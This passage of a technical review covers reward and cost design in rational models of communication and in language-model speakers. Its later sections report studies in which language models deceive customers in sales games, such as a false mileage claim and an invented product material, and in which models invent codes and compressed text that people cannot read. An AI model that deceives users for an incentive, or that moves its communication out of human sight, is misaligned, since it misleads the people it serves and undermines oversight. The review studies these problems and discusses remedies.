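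Counting words beyond the logical minimum therefore overstates verbosity. A perfect listener could do without one of the words in "small blue pin," but the full phrase may be the better message for a real listener. Degen and colleagues also note evidence that extra description can help people find the target faster, a benefit that a measure of final success misses.

### Cost, α and salience

Critics object that RSA models explain little if researchers choose the parameter values after seeing the data. *Looking forward* (2025), a survey of linguistic theory and methods, argues that RSA models tend to have many free parameters, some of them hard to interpret psychologically, and that they cover toy domains.

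In the three-shape example, a speaker with α = 4 and c = 0.2 says "blue square" 78% of the time, as does a speaker with α = 2.85 and c = 0. Descriptions of the blue square alone therefore can't distinguish the two speakers. Descriptions of the blue circle can, because "circle" is enough to identify it. The first speaker says just "circle" 66% of the time, while the second says it 47% of the time and "blue circle" equally often. Data from several kinds of scene can therefore separate cost from α, provided that the same values have to fit all of them.

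Degen and colleagues fitted five parameters to their experiment, including separate costs for color and size. The most likely costs were 0.02 and 0.03, and the informativeness weight, which plays the role of α, was 31.4. On the scale of c in the scene with the shapes, these costs are roughly 0.001 per word, far below the 0.69 at which a useful second word stops being worthwhile. Degen and colleagues concluded that the data didn't justify including any cost. Typing one more adjective takes little effort, so the result may not carry over to longer messages. Still, cost contributes almost nothing to one of the model's best fits to freely chosen descriptions.

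The value of α also varies between studies. It is 1 in Frank and Goodman's paper and over 30 in this one. Part of the gap comes from the graded meanings, which leave only small differences between messages, such as 0.48 against 0.50, so a large α is needed to turn them into strong preferences. The value of α therefore shouldn't be read as a measure of how rational people are in general.

The best answer to the objection is to set the cost in the experiment instead of estimating it afterwards. Goodman and Frank describe a reference game in which messages had prices in dollars, and another in which the experimenters controlled how quickly the speaker could type with an on-screen keyboard. In both, participants' interpretations shifted with the cost as the model predicts. These experiments show that listeners take a speaker's costs into account, but they are less direct evidence of how speakers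 weigh those costs.

Another objection is that speakers mention whatever stands out. If color catches the eye more than size does, people will name it more often, and a researcher fitting the model could mistake this for a difference in utterance cost. In the PRO model, which Degen and colleagues discuss as the leading rival, the speaker first selects a property that singles out the target, if there is one, and then adds others with a probability that depends on their salience and on how eager the speaker is to over-describe.

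PRO reproduces the gap between color and size. Degen and colleagues reply that it does not readily explain why people add color more often in varied scenes or for oddly colored objects, both of which graded meanings predict. This is a strong objection to treating salience as a fixed preference for color, but a weaker one to salience in general, since a blue banana is also more eye-catching than a yellow one. Degen and colleagues themselves mention the salience of color as a possible reason for giving color words higher values than size words, and they estimated those values from the same descriptions that their model then had to explain.

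### The bias toward random messages

Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, asked what the chain of speakers and listeners is optimizing. Many researchers had assumed that each round of reasoning improves average utility. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that each round instead improves, or at least never worsens, the quantity

G = H(U | M) + α · E[utility]

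where E[utility] is the average utility and H(U | M) is the entropy of the speaker's choice, a measure of how unpredictable the message is once the meaning is fixed. Entropy is highest when the speaker chooses at random.

For the blue square, with c = 0.2 and α = 1, a speaker who always says "blue square" has a utility of −0.40 and no entropy, for a total of −0.40. The RSA speaker, who says it 45% of the time, has a lower average utility of −0.67 but an entropy of 1.07, so its total under the model's objective is higher, at 0.40.

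Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret entropy as saved effort, because choosing words precisely takes work. The model therefore has two kinds of effort, one for the words themselves and one for selecting them, and α determines how heavily the second counts. The results can be odd. In their simulations where the words themselves required no effort, further reasoning raised average utility at α = 1.2 and lowered it at α = 0.9. They also gave the speaker an extra word, "friend", that was true of every item in the set. At α = 0.5, the RSA speaker used all the words almost equally often, so the listener learned very little.

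Their alternative comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory about compressing a signal while limiting the damage. It replaces the reward for randomness with a charge for information: the speaker pays for each bit that the message carries about the meaning. The speaker's rule becomes

S(u | m) ∝ S(u) · exp(α · U(u; m))

where S(u) is how often the speaker uses the message overall, across all meanings. A message that is useful for many meanings thus gains an advantage, and the calculation updates S(u) at every round. With α = 0.5, this speaker always says "friend". That is just as uninformative as choosing at random, but it is simpler, and it resembles what people do when they can't be bothered to be specific.

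Human data do not yet distinguish the two versions. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared both with an earlier experiment in which people had to work out which face a speaker meant from words such as "glasses" and "hat". The best RSA listener (α = 0.9, one round of reasoning) correlated with the participants at 0.98, and the best rate-distortion listener (α = 1.2, five rounds) at 0.97. The comparison also covered only listeners, so it did not test the bias toward random messages, which is a claim about speakers.

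The speaker's randomness also creates a practical difficulty, because the probabilities depend on which alternatives the researcher lists. Suppose the researcher adds "angular" to the speaker's options for the blue square. The word fits both squares, so it is exactly as useful as "square". At α = 1 and c = 0.2, adding it lowers the probability of "blue square" from 0.45 to 0.35, although the shapes and the best message haven't changed. In open conversation, nobody can list every alternative.

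### Comparing language models with the model

RSA assigns a probability to every message, as a language model does, so it can serve as a benchmark for one. In *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, Jian and Siddharth (2024) compared RSA with Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They built 2,940 reference games from descriptions of furniture. Each game had seven objects, each with a type, color, size and direction. They prompted the model to use as few words as possible.

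Jian and Siddharth then compared the probabilities for 386,510 candidate descriptions. Llama generated some of these, and a set of rules built the rest by combining or omitting features. Their RSA speaker had a penalty that grew with the logarithm of a description's length. They judged whether a description was true of an object in two ways, by applying a rule and by asking Llama.

The linear correlation between the two sets of probabilities was weak, about 0.30 when the rule judged truth and 0.29 when Llama did. The rank correlation was higher, at 0.74 and 0.61, but much of that came from separating the two groups of candidates. Among the descriptions Llama had generated, the rank correlation ranged from −0.25 to 0.50. Llama tended to favor full descriptions that listed an object's features over shorter ones that were sufficient in context. Changing α from 0.2 to 3 made no real difference.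 Jian and Siddharth found no clear evidence that language models are good pragmatic speakers.

The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested one small model from 2024. It measured agreement with RSA, not with people. Human speakers, like Llama, depart from the basic RSA model by describing too much, so a low correlation does not show that Llama was less human-like than RSA. The study also did not check whether listeners would have understood the descriptions.

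Newer work has brought in human listeners. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a party game in which the speaker sees a target number on a scale, such as hot to cold, and gives a clue of a few words. One person gave "early winter" as a clue for a point about three quarters of the way to cold. The researchers recruited 708 people to write clues and guess the numbers. They tested models ranging from one with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

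As listeners, the largest models guessed almost as accurately as people did, and adding RSA made no significant difference. Using RSA to choose among possible clues improved the models as speakers, and by more than asking them to reason step by step first. Models seem able to interpret clues well without automatically using that skill when they write them. The calculation set α to 1 and gave all clues the same cost, so the improvement came entirely from the success term.

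Other researchers have put RSA into the prompt. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) gave models a worked example of reasoning about the speaker's possible goals and about likely prices, which brought their reading of exaggerated prices closer to people's. Mentioning only the goals helped less.

Language models may also help with the problem of listing alternatives. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026), a language model proposed descriptions of a target and judged which items each description was true of, while ordinary code counted how many of the other items each one ruled out. If no description ruled out all of them, the language model added a detail to the best ones, for up to five rounds. For the blue square, such a procedure would begin with "blue" or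 "square", each of which leaves one other shape, and then try "blue square". It never calculates a cost, but it keeps messages short by stopping as soon as a description rules out all the other items.

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that language models were reliable at proposing alternatives but weaker at judging them by formal criteria. RSA depends on such judgments, because an error about which items a message fits changes the literal listener, and the rest of the RSA model is built on that listener.

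## What it means for the listener to understand

The speaker in the RSA model scores a message by the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the target. Vaduguru and colleagues, when they built their training data, asked only whether a listener model had picked the right image. Both are measures of listener success, but they can favor different messages, and researchers have used several others:

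- the right pick: 1 if the listener chooses the target and 0 if not
- the log probability that the listener gives to the target
- a correct answer to a question about the message's content
- a good action, taken because of the message
- a quick response
- early understanding: how well the listener is doing at each point in the message, averaged over the whole

Different measures of understanding can give different results for the same directions to a patio. Suppose the building has two patios, and a visitor who reads "on the patio" is 60% sure which one the host means and chooses correctly. The choice scores 1 for accuracy, but its log probability is −0.51, well below the maximum of zero. The visitor may fail a question about which floor the patio is on, yet still get there by following the other guests. Someone who has to stop to check a map also gets there, but late.

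### A correct pick or a log probability

Jacob, Farina and Andreas, in *Regularized Conventions*, write the payoffs in their simplest form. If m is the meaning the speaker has in mind, u the message and m′ the listener's interpretation, then

speaker's payoff = 1[m′ = m] − c(u)

listener's payoff = 1[m′ = m]

The bracket equals 1 when the two meanings match and 0 otherwise, and c(u) is the cost of the message. Only the speaker's payoff includes this cost. Over many rounds, the speaker's average payoff is the listener's chance of being right, minus the cost.

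In the three-shape scene, adding "square" to "blue" raises the literal listener's chance of finding the blue square from ½ to 1. If we measure success by this probability, the second word is worth including only if the penalty per word is below 0.5. With log probability, the limit was 0.69. At a penalty of 0.6 per word, the speaker should therefore say "blue" under the first measure and "blue square" under the second.

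The gap can be much wider, because the logarithm responds to ratios and the plain chance to differences:

| Listener's chance rises from | Gain in chance | Gain in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.095 |

Suppose a listener has to find one document among a hundred, and each well-chosen word rules out half of those that remain. Seven words are enough to identify it. With a penalty of 0.05 per word, the full description scores 1 − 0.35, or 0.65, compared with 0.01 for silence. But the first word alone raises the chance of success by only 0.01, less than its penalty, so a speaker who judges each word by its immediate effect never starts. If the score uses the logarithm of the chance of success instead, every halving adds the same 0.69. This matters because training improves a model in small steps and may never reach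 a good message if the steps toward it don't raise the score.

The plain payoff can also make it rational to say nothing. In a game with four images, a listener who hears nothing still guesses correctly a quarter of the time, for a payoff of 0.25. A four-word description that always identifies the right image earns only 0.2 if each word subtracts 0.2. With log probability instead, the same description scores −0.8 and silence scores −1.39, so speaking is better.

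Differences between readers matter too. One message might give every reader a 0.7 chance of understanding, while another gives nine readers in ten a 0.99 chance and the tenth a 0.01 chance. The second has the higher average chance (0.89), but the first has the higher average log probability (−0.36 against −0.47), because the logarithm heavily penalizes a very low chance of understanding for any reader. Such a heavy penalty seems right for a warning label but excessive for a restaurant recommendation.

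The two measures nearly agree when the listener is almost certain to understand. In the earlier patio example, the full address was worth sending if the penalty per word was below about 0.013, and using log probability raises that limit only to 0.014. The choice of measure matters most when listeners often fail to understand.

A listener model can assign a probability to every item, but a person usually clicks on only one, so tests with human listeners tend to count correct picks.

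### Understanding before the message ends

People start interpreting a sentence before it is over. In *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations*, Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues (2026) built this into the reward. The simulated listener guessed the meaning after every word, and the reward was its average log probability across those guesses.

Researchers wanted to explain why people tend to keep a verb close to the words that depend on it. Pairs of small neural networks learned artificial languages in which either the subject or the object could come first, with each order equally common, and then used them to communicate. One of the two phrases was longer, so the order affected how far the verb was from its subject and object.

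When only the listener's final guess counted, the networks put the shorter phrase first. That order keeps related words close together in languages where the verb comes first but pushes them apart in languages where it comes last. When every guess counted, the networks came to prefer the order that kept related words close in both types of language. Changing the success term changed how the speakers arranged their sentences, even though every sentence was nine tokens long. This result comes from only one kind of network, because a second kind never learned to communicate reliably when the reward was averaged over all the guesses.

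For the blue circle, the same calculation gives an average log probability of −0.35, because the literal listener gives it a probability of ½ after "blue" and 1 after "blue circle". If "circle" comes first, the listener is certain from the first word, and the average is zero. A measure taken only at the end would score the two orders equally.

When messages can vary in length, averaging rewards the speaker for padding the end of the message. Adding an empty word, as in "blue circle there", gives the listener a third guess that is also certain, which raises the average from −0.35 to −0.23. The simulations avoided this problem by fixing the length. Summing the log probabilities instead of averaging them would make the empty word neutral, and a penalty per word would then discourage it.

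### Acting on the message

A speaker can often say less when the listener only needs to know what to do. *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2026) formalizes this by grouping all the meanings that call for the same best action. Its measure of uncertainty, pragmatic entropy, is the smallest average number of bits needed to specify that action.

Suppose that four forecasts are equally likely: drizzle, rain, a storm and sunshine. Identifying the forecast takes two bits. If the listener only has to decide whether to take an umbrella, the first three are equivalent, and the decision takes about 0.81 bits on average. "Take an umbrella" is then as useful as a full forecast, but it isn't enough for deciding whether to go sailing, because it doesn't distinguish drizzle from a storm.

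A listener can also act confidently on a message and still do the wrong thing, a problem that is hidden when the listener only has to pick from a set of images. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) separated confident action from correct action in a building game. Three speakers each saw a different side of the same Lego structure, and a builder who saw none of these views had to assemble it from their instructions. Language models played every part, communicating in text.

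Each turn received a score from 0 to 6. An illegal move scored 0, and a request for clarification scored 1. A legal move scored at least 2 and earned more points if, for instance, it matched the finished structure or the speaker's own view of it. Counting only the instructions that led to a move would have missed most of these distinctions.

The game was hard because the models had to communicate. A single model that could see all three views and had a tool that suggested useful moves ended with about 92% of the structure complete. When the speakers and builder were separate but could all see every view, they ended with 40% to 46% complete, a gain of 10 to 16 percentage points over the starting boards, many of which were partly built. When the views were private and the builder was the same small model, GPT-4.1-mini, the gain was 6 to 8 points under the standard instructions, even with a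 tool for testing moves.

Longer instructions went with more failed moves and lower scores when GPT-4.1-mini was the builder, but there was no clear relation for the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. This is a correlation, and speakers may have written more when the situation was harder to describe. The stronger builder also made legal moves from inaccurate instructions more often, but those moves were no more correct, so a capable listener can act sensibly on a false message without working out what is true.

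VanderHoeven and colleagues also propose a graded measure of how much of an instruction a listener can recover:

recoverability = |said ∩ known| ÷ |said ∪ (known − on the board)|

Here "said" is the set of facts the message conveys, "known" is what the speaker's private view shows, and "on the board" is what everyone can already see. If a speaker knows four useful facts and gives three of them, the score is ¾. VanderHoeven and colleagues argue that padding lowers the score too, but under this formula it does so only if it adds something the speaker's view does not support. A speaker who gives all four facts and repeats one already on the board scores 5 ÷ 5, or 1. Penalizing that repetition requires a separate term.

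### Why partners trained together drift

Every measure so far depends on who the listener is. The listener could be a person, a model that stays fixed while the speaker learns, or a model that learns alongside the speaker. People are usually the listeners that matter in the end, but they are too slow and expensive to judge the many messages needed for training.

The payoff in *Regularized Conventions* shows why models that learn together can be a problem. Any code that gives each meaning its own word earns full marks, provided both partners use it. Jacob and colleagues give the example of two colors that English speakers would call "blue" and "purple" when they appear side by side. A pair that calls the first "purple" and the second "green" does just as well, so success alone doesn't show whether a pair uses the words as English speakers do.

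A pair that starts with ordinary English can reach such a code by accident:

1. The speaker happens to say "blue" for the purple item, and the listener happens to choose correctly.
2. Both receive a reward, so training makes the speaker more likely to say "blue" for purple and the listener more likely to choose purple on hearing it.
3. The mistake now succeeds more often, earns more rewards and grows stronger.
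4. Eventually the pair never fails, although anyone else who heard "blue" would choose a different item.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) reports an example of what researchers call language drift. In a simple game about objects and their properties, listeners trained alongside their speakers correctly identified some objects from messages that were wrong.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes several kinds of drift. In structural drift, the messages stop being well-formed language. In semantic drift, they stay fluent but no longer describe the target. Pragmatic drift is harder to notice because the messages can be fluent and accurate. According to the review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), it arises when speaker and listener have adapted to each other, so that people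 interpret a message differently from the way the speaker assumes. Lazaridou and colleagues measured it by comparing how often the trained listener and human listeners found the target from the same messages.

Lazaridou and colleagues used a game in which a listener chose between two images, and ordinary English captions were good enough for it. When the images were similar, people picked the right one 81% of the time from a caption chosen at random, and 97% of the time when a human speaker had chosen the caption with both images in view. A speaker model therefore only needed to learn which caption to use. They froze a captioning model, had it write 20 candidates, and trained a separate component to choose among them, so the reward could change which caption the speaker chose but not how the captions were written. This speaker communicated better with people than the alternatives they tried.

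Freezing the listener is another safeguard. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) notes that a fixed listener largely prevents drift, because messages stay tied to the language the listener originally learned. But a speaker trained against it for long enough may still discover odd phrases that happen to steer that particular model.

Jacob and colleagues instead add a penalty to each player's payoff for departing from the words' default meanings. The penalty is a KL term, as in RLHF, and its weight determines how far the pair may stretch a word. With a moderate weight, "blue" can refer to a purplish color when the other colors in view make that clear, but "green" can't. On a set of color descriptions written by people, the method found the intended color 83.6% of the time, against 83.4% for RSA and 83.3% for a literal listener. These differences are too small to show that the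 method interprets people better, but it kept to ordinary word meanings without losing accuracy. It also predicts that listeners will take the longer of two synonymous expressions to mean the less usual event, which the basic RSA model can't do.

### Codes that only models can read

Models can depart from ordinary language without joint training. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) asked models for a concise code. A speaker model saw ten images, invented a small dictionary for them and described one image to a listener model. GPT-4o, for example, invented "Lionblade" for a flag showing a lion with a sword.

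When the targets were flags and messages were about ten characters long, the listener found the target 89% of the time if the speaker used its code and 79% if it used natural language. The code also did better than natural language on ordinary photographs. When the listener was not told that the speaker was using a code, its accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points lower on flags, enough to cancel the code's advantage, and 30 to 40 points lower on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes.

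The efficiency gain is smaller than it looks. The dictionaries had about ten entries for ten images, so many of the invented words were in effect names for single pictures. When the speaker shares its dictionary, the listener first has to read all of the definitions, which aren't counted in the ten characters. An invented code saves words overall only if the partners use it many times, as people do with a convention, but each round of these experiments had a new set of images.

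Fifteen people also played as listeners, without the dictionary. They identified 43% of the flags from the code and 85% from natural language. The comparison is not quite fair to the code, because its descriptions were one word long and the natural ones could have up to five. But GPT-4o identified 71% from the same one-word messages, also without the dictionary. A speaker trained with GPT-4o as its listener would therefore be rewarded for many messages that people could not follow.

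In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress long documents without keeping them readable, using a mix of languages, symbols and emojis. The compressed text, which they call BabelTele, was 27.9% of the original length and kept 99.5% of the meaning by their measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro could still answer questions about the compressed documents accurately, but university students did worse than they had with the originals.

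How well a model understands compressed text also depends on which model compressed it. In one test, DeepSeek answered 94% of questions correctly from the original texts, 90% from versions compressed by GPT-5.4 and 70% from versions compressed by Kimi. It scored 79% on texts it had compressed itself, so a model does not always understand its own compressed text best. GPT-5.4 compressed less than the other models in a separate comparison, which may explain part of its advantage.

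BabelTele is a useful extreme case for anyone designing a reward. Its text would score very well on a reward based only on a model's answers and the number of tokens. A KL term should discourage such text, because it is very improbable as ordinary language. Its perplexity (e raised to the average surprisal per token) was 177 under the base model Llama-3-8B, compared with 10 for the originals and 11 for ordinary summaries. That may not matter for notes passed between programs. But if the message is for a person, the listener model used in training has to fail to understand what a person would fail to understand.

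### Success without honesty

A speaker in a reference game has little reason to mislead the listener. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) explains why such games can't reveal when speakers would mislead. It compares a speaker who wants the listener to have accurate beliefs, one who wants the listener to take the single best action, and one who wants the listener's choices to do well on average. All three behave identically in a reference game, because choosing correctly only requires knowing which object is the target.

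They therefore designed a game in which every choice has some value. Objects earn points for their color and shape, and the speaker can make one statement, true or false, about what a feature is worth. In simulations, the speaker who cared about beliefs was always truthful, and the listener made the best choice 50% of the time. The speaker who cared about the best action was truthful only 33% of the time, and the listener made the best choice 77% of the time.

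A later version of the game, in which a tour guide advises a tourist about mushrooms, shows how a false statement can help. Suppose that spots are worth one point and only one of the three available mushrooms is spotted. If the tourist chooses each mushroom with probability proportional to e raised to its expected value, then a tourist told "spots are worth 1" picks the spotted one 58% of the time. Saying "spots are worth 2" is false but raises this to 79%, because the exaggeration makes the tourist's choice less random.

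The exaggeration hurts listeners later. In the 2021 simulations, listeners who had heard from the action-focused speaker earned less in other situations than those who had heard the truth (0.49 points against 0.54). Speakers who considered all nine possible objects, instead of only the three in front of the listener, were more truthful. Dishonesty was rewarded mainly because the success term covered a single decision.

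Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, ran the game with people. They treated truthfulness as a matter of the listener's beliefs and relevance as a matter of the listener's actions, and found that people pursue both. When the two conflicted, participants made a graded trade-off instead of always putting one first. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a formal version of the model in code, gives the utility as

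U = w · relevance + (1 − w) · truthfulness − cost

where truthfulness is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The weight w here balances relevance against truth and is separate from the cost weight λ. When participants could choose any statement, the best-fitting w was 0.55 with neutral instructions, 0.35 when the instructions favored truth and 0.85 when they favored relevance. People are not purely truthful speakers in this game, but a success term based only on the listener's actions doesn't describe them either.

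Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, had seven language models play the mushroom game. In the two cases where they could compare a model before and after RLHF, the training made it more truthful and more helpful. Asking models to reason step by step made them more helpful but often less truthful, and the fitted weight moved strongly toward helpfulness in four of the seven. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were always truthful when free to choose any statement, so they could avoid the conflict. In more realistic settings, the models put honesty first.

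Those models are now old, but Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted a related model of polite speech to newer ones in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. The trade-offs shifted predictably when the models were prompted to prioritize certain goals, so a model's honesty depends partly on its instructions. A small amount of reasoning strengthened the models' existing tendencies.

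The conflict is greatest when the speaker wants something the listener may not. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) lists ways to sell a house in a noisy area. Asked whether the area is quiet, the seller can admit that it is lively, call it peaceful, or say something true about a nearby bakery instead.

A length penalty makes withholding the fact more attractive. Suppose a pitch that mentions the noise needs eight more words and lowers the chance of a sale from 0.7 to 0.5. If success means a sale and the penalty λ is 0.01 per word, the honest pitch scores 0.2 lower because a sale is less likely and another 0.08 lower because of the extra words.

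Models sell this way under some conditions. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), a buyer model questioned a salesperson model about a product's drawback. A judge that saw only the conversation, not the facts, gave more honest sellers worse sales scores. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win customers. One trained version's pitch for a watch accessory praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentioned silicone. The untrained version's pitch did not mention the material.

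*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) graded answers against the facts. In one example, with permissive instructions and a strong incentive to sell, Gemini 3.1 Pro told a buyer that a car had done 90,000 km when it had done 150,000. When asked about accidents, it described two minor collisions as "very minor cosmetic bumps", which counted as misleading under the grading rule. One conversation can't show how often this happens.

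The log probability penalizes false messages less here than it did in the RSA model, where a false message scored minus infinity. A trained listener model rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero, so a false message loses only a finite amount and can still get the highest score if it is short enough.

Judging the seller by what the buyer knows afterward, instead of by whether the sale goes through, would catch the false mileage, because a buyer who believed the seller would give the wrong figure when tested. Omissions are harder to catch. If the buyer were tested only on the price and the number of bedrooms, a pitch that never mentioned the noise would get full marks, and it would be shorter than one that did.

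## Measuring the cost of a message

Most of the calculations so far subtract a fixed amount for every word. Counting words is easy, and it is usually good enough for a short description of a shape or a photograph. But two messages with the same number of words can take very different amounts of effort to read. The measure matters in training because a model learns to reduce whatever the penalty counts, even if that makes its messages harder to read.

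### Words, tokens and characters

Developers of language models usually count tokens, not words, because companies charge for text by the token. The choice of unit can change how much shorter one phrase is than another. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) uses pairs of phrases with the same meaning, such as "noticed the old house's roof" and "noticed the roof of the old house". The possessive is two words shorter but only one token shorter, because "'s" is a separate token. A penalty of 0.01 per word therefore favors the possessive twice as strongly as the same penalty per token.

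When people type, characters measure effort better than words do. Degen and colleagues tried a cost that combined the average number of characters their participants typed, including shortcuts such as "yel" for "yellow", with how rare the description was in books from 1950 to 2008. This measure gives "blue" a lower cost than "turquoise" because it is shorter and more common, whereas counting words gives them the same cost.

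### Surprisal and reading effort

None of these counts measures how hard a message is to read. Readers slow down at words they did not expect, so researchers often use surprisal to estimate reading effort. The surprisal of a message is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, the quantity that pretraining reduces.

A longer message usually has a higher surprisal because every token adds to the total. But predictable words add very little, so a single unexpected word can add as much as a whole phrase.

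The probabilities come from a language model, and a stronger model isn't necessarily a better choice. Clark and colleagues point out that larger models often match human reading times less well than smaller ones, and that restricting a model's memory improves the match. People lose track of the beginning of a long sentence, whereas a current model can attend to all of it. Surprisal computed by a powerful model may therefore miss some of what makes a text hard for a person.

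Surprisal also depends on who is reading. *A model of rational interlocutors* defines the cost of an utterance as how unusual it is for a particular partner, whereas the RSA model treats cost as a property of the words alone. "Myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" are both two words long, but only someone with medical training is likely to find them equally easy to understand.

### Who bears the cost

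A message from a language model takes computing as well as the reader's effort, and somebody has to pay for it.

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that Anthropic charges $20 for every million tokens that Claude Opus 5.5 writes. An answer of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, costs two cents to generate. If someone takes three minutes to read it and their time is worth $20 an hour, reading it costs a dollar. On these figures, reading the answer costs 50 times as much as generating it, so saving tokens by making the text harder to read would be a false economy.

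When a model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own, it receives the conversation so far as input at each step. The customer pays for the same words repeatedly, so short messages save money whether or not anyone reads them. Companies reduce the cost of this repetition by charging less for text the model has already processed. Clark and colleagues ran five coding sessions with each of several models. The sessions cost $29.59 with GLM 5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $12.35 with Claude Opus 5.5, although Opus 5.5 was more than four times as expensive per token. The service they used did not offer the discount for GLM 5.

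### Linear and logarithmic cost

A linear cost charges the same amount for the hundredth word as for the second. A logarithmic cost, like the one Jian and Siddharth used, charges less for each additional word. If C(u) = ln|u|, the speaker's utility in the RSA model becomes

U(u; m) = ln L0(m | u) − ln|u| = ln( L0(m | u) ÷ |u| )

The speaker therefore looks for the message with the highest chance of success per word. In the scene with the three shapes, "blue" uses one word and gives the listener a ½ chance of finding the blue square, while "blue square" uses two words and makes success certain. Both come to ½ per word, so they tie whatever the value of the rationality parameter.

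The table compares what one more word costs under each rule:

| Word added | Linear cost, 0.2 per word | Logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 3rd | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 10th | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 100th | 0.20 | 0.01 |

A logarithmic cost penalizes added words more in short messages than in long ones. Adding a ten-word sentence to a five-word reply raises the cost by 1.10, but adding it to a 200-word answer raises the cost by only 0.05. The sentence takes about as long to read in both cases, so a linear cost is a better measure of reading time. The logarithm of zero is also minus infinity, so an empty message would score better than any other, and researchers who use a logarithmic cost have to exclude it.

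Another measure compares a message with something else, for instance by dividing the length of a summary by the length of the original. An extra word then raises the ratio five times as much for a 100-word passage as for a 500-word one.

### Why people add words they could leave out

Brevity and ease of understanding can conflict where a word is optional. English speakers can say "My boss confirmed that we were absolutely crazy" or leave out "that". The shorter sentence means the same, but speakers often keep the word, especially when what follows is hard to predict. According to the theory of uniform information density, they do this to spread information evenly, so that the listener doesn't have to take in too much at once.

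Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, give probabilities that show how this works. After "My boss confirmed", one of their models gave "that" a probability of about 0.5 and "we" only 0.0005, perhaps because a noun phrase such as "the date" often follows "confirmed". The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Without "that", the listener meets "we" directly, with a surprisal of 7.6.
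2. With "that", the extra word has a surprisal of only 0.7, and it signals that a clause is coming.
3. Suppose the probability of "we" after "that" is 0.05. Its surprisal is then 3.0, and the two words together come to 3.7.

Adding "that" after "confirmed" halves the surprisal at this point, and no single word is as hard to predict. After "My boss thinks", the same model gave "I" a probability of 0.63 (a surprisal of 0.46) and "that" a probability of 0.09 (a surprisal of 2.4), so adding "that" makes the sentence both longer and less predictable. A cost per word always favors leaving out "that". A cost based on surprisal favors keeping it after "confirmed" and dropping it after "thinks", which is closer to what people do.

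Researchers have two measures of how evenly surprisal is spread across a text. Local uniformity is the average squared difference in surprisal between each word and the one before it. Global uniformity is the variance of surprisal across the whole text. Lower values of either mean a more even text. Suppose three words have surprisals of 2, 8 and 2, and a four-word version of the same sentence has 2, 4, 4 and 2. The total is 12 in both cases, but the longer version is more even by both measures, with the local one falling from 36 to 2.7 and the global one from 8 to 1.

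Information tends to be spread more evenly across neighboring words than across a whole text. Li and Xu give the example of a professional speech, which may open with greetings that carry little information and then become dense. They cite research showing that information density in long texts tends to rise and fall, with jumps where the topic changes.

The evidence that speakers aim for uniformity is mixed. In *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*, Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026) used language models to generate alternatives to what speakers said in real conversations, then tested whether surprisal, uniformity or length best predicted the speakers' choices. Surprisal was the best predictor when the alternatives made the same point as the speaker's words. Length and uniformity were weaker and less consistent predictors.

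Utting and colleagues interpret this surprisal as the speaker's effort, since familiar phrases are well practiced and come easily. To model the listener, who doesn't yet know what the speaker means, they compared the speaker's words with anything that might plausibly have come next. Surprisal can therefore represent either party's effort, depending on the alternatives. Their alternatives came from language models, and nobody knows which ones the speakers actually considered.

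### Length against surprisal in a training reward

Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, compared the two costs by training a model on each. Their interest was in how children learn to talk by finding out whether other people have understood them. They therefore designed a game that rewards a model for being understood:

1. The speaker model reads a passage and writes a summary.
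2. The listener model sees the summary, but not the passage, and answers a question about the passage.
3. A program compares the listener's answer with the correct one by measuring how much of the wording they share in the same order.

The speaker was T5-small, a model from Google with about 60 million parameters. The listener was a version of T5 that had already learned from 17 sets of questions and answers, and it stayed frozen throughout. Without a cost, the speaker could succeed by copying out the whole passage. Stöpler and colleagues therefore scored each round as

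score = (1 − λ) × answer quality − λ × (length of summary ÷ length of passage)

and, in a second version, replaced the two lengths with surprisals. *From partners to populations* (2021) writes the RSA speaker's utility in the same form, with a weight of 1 − w on the log probability and w on the cost.

The formula determines how much answer quality the speaker should give up for a shorter summary. Suppose a cut shortens the summary by 10% of the passage's length. At λ = 0.1, the cut is worthwhile only if answer quality falls by less than about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit rises to 0.1 at λ = 0.5 and to 0.9 at λ = 0.9, where almost any loss is acceptable.

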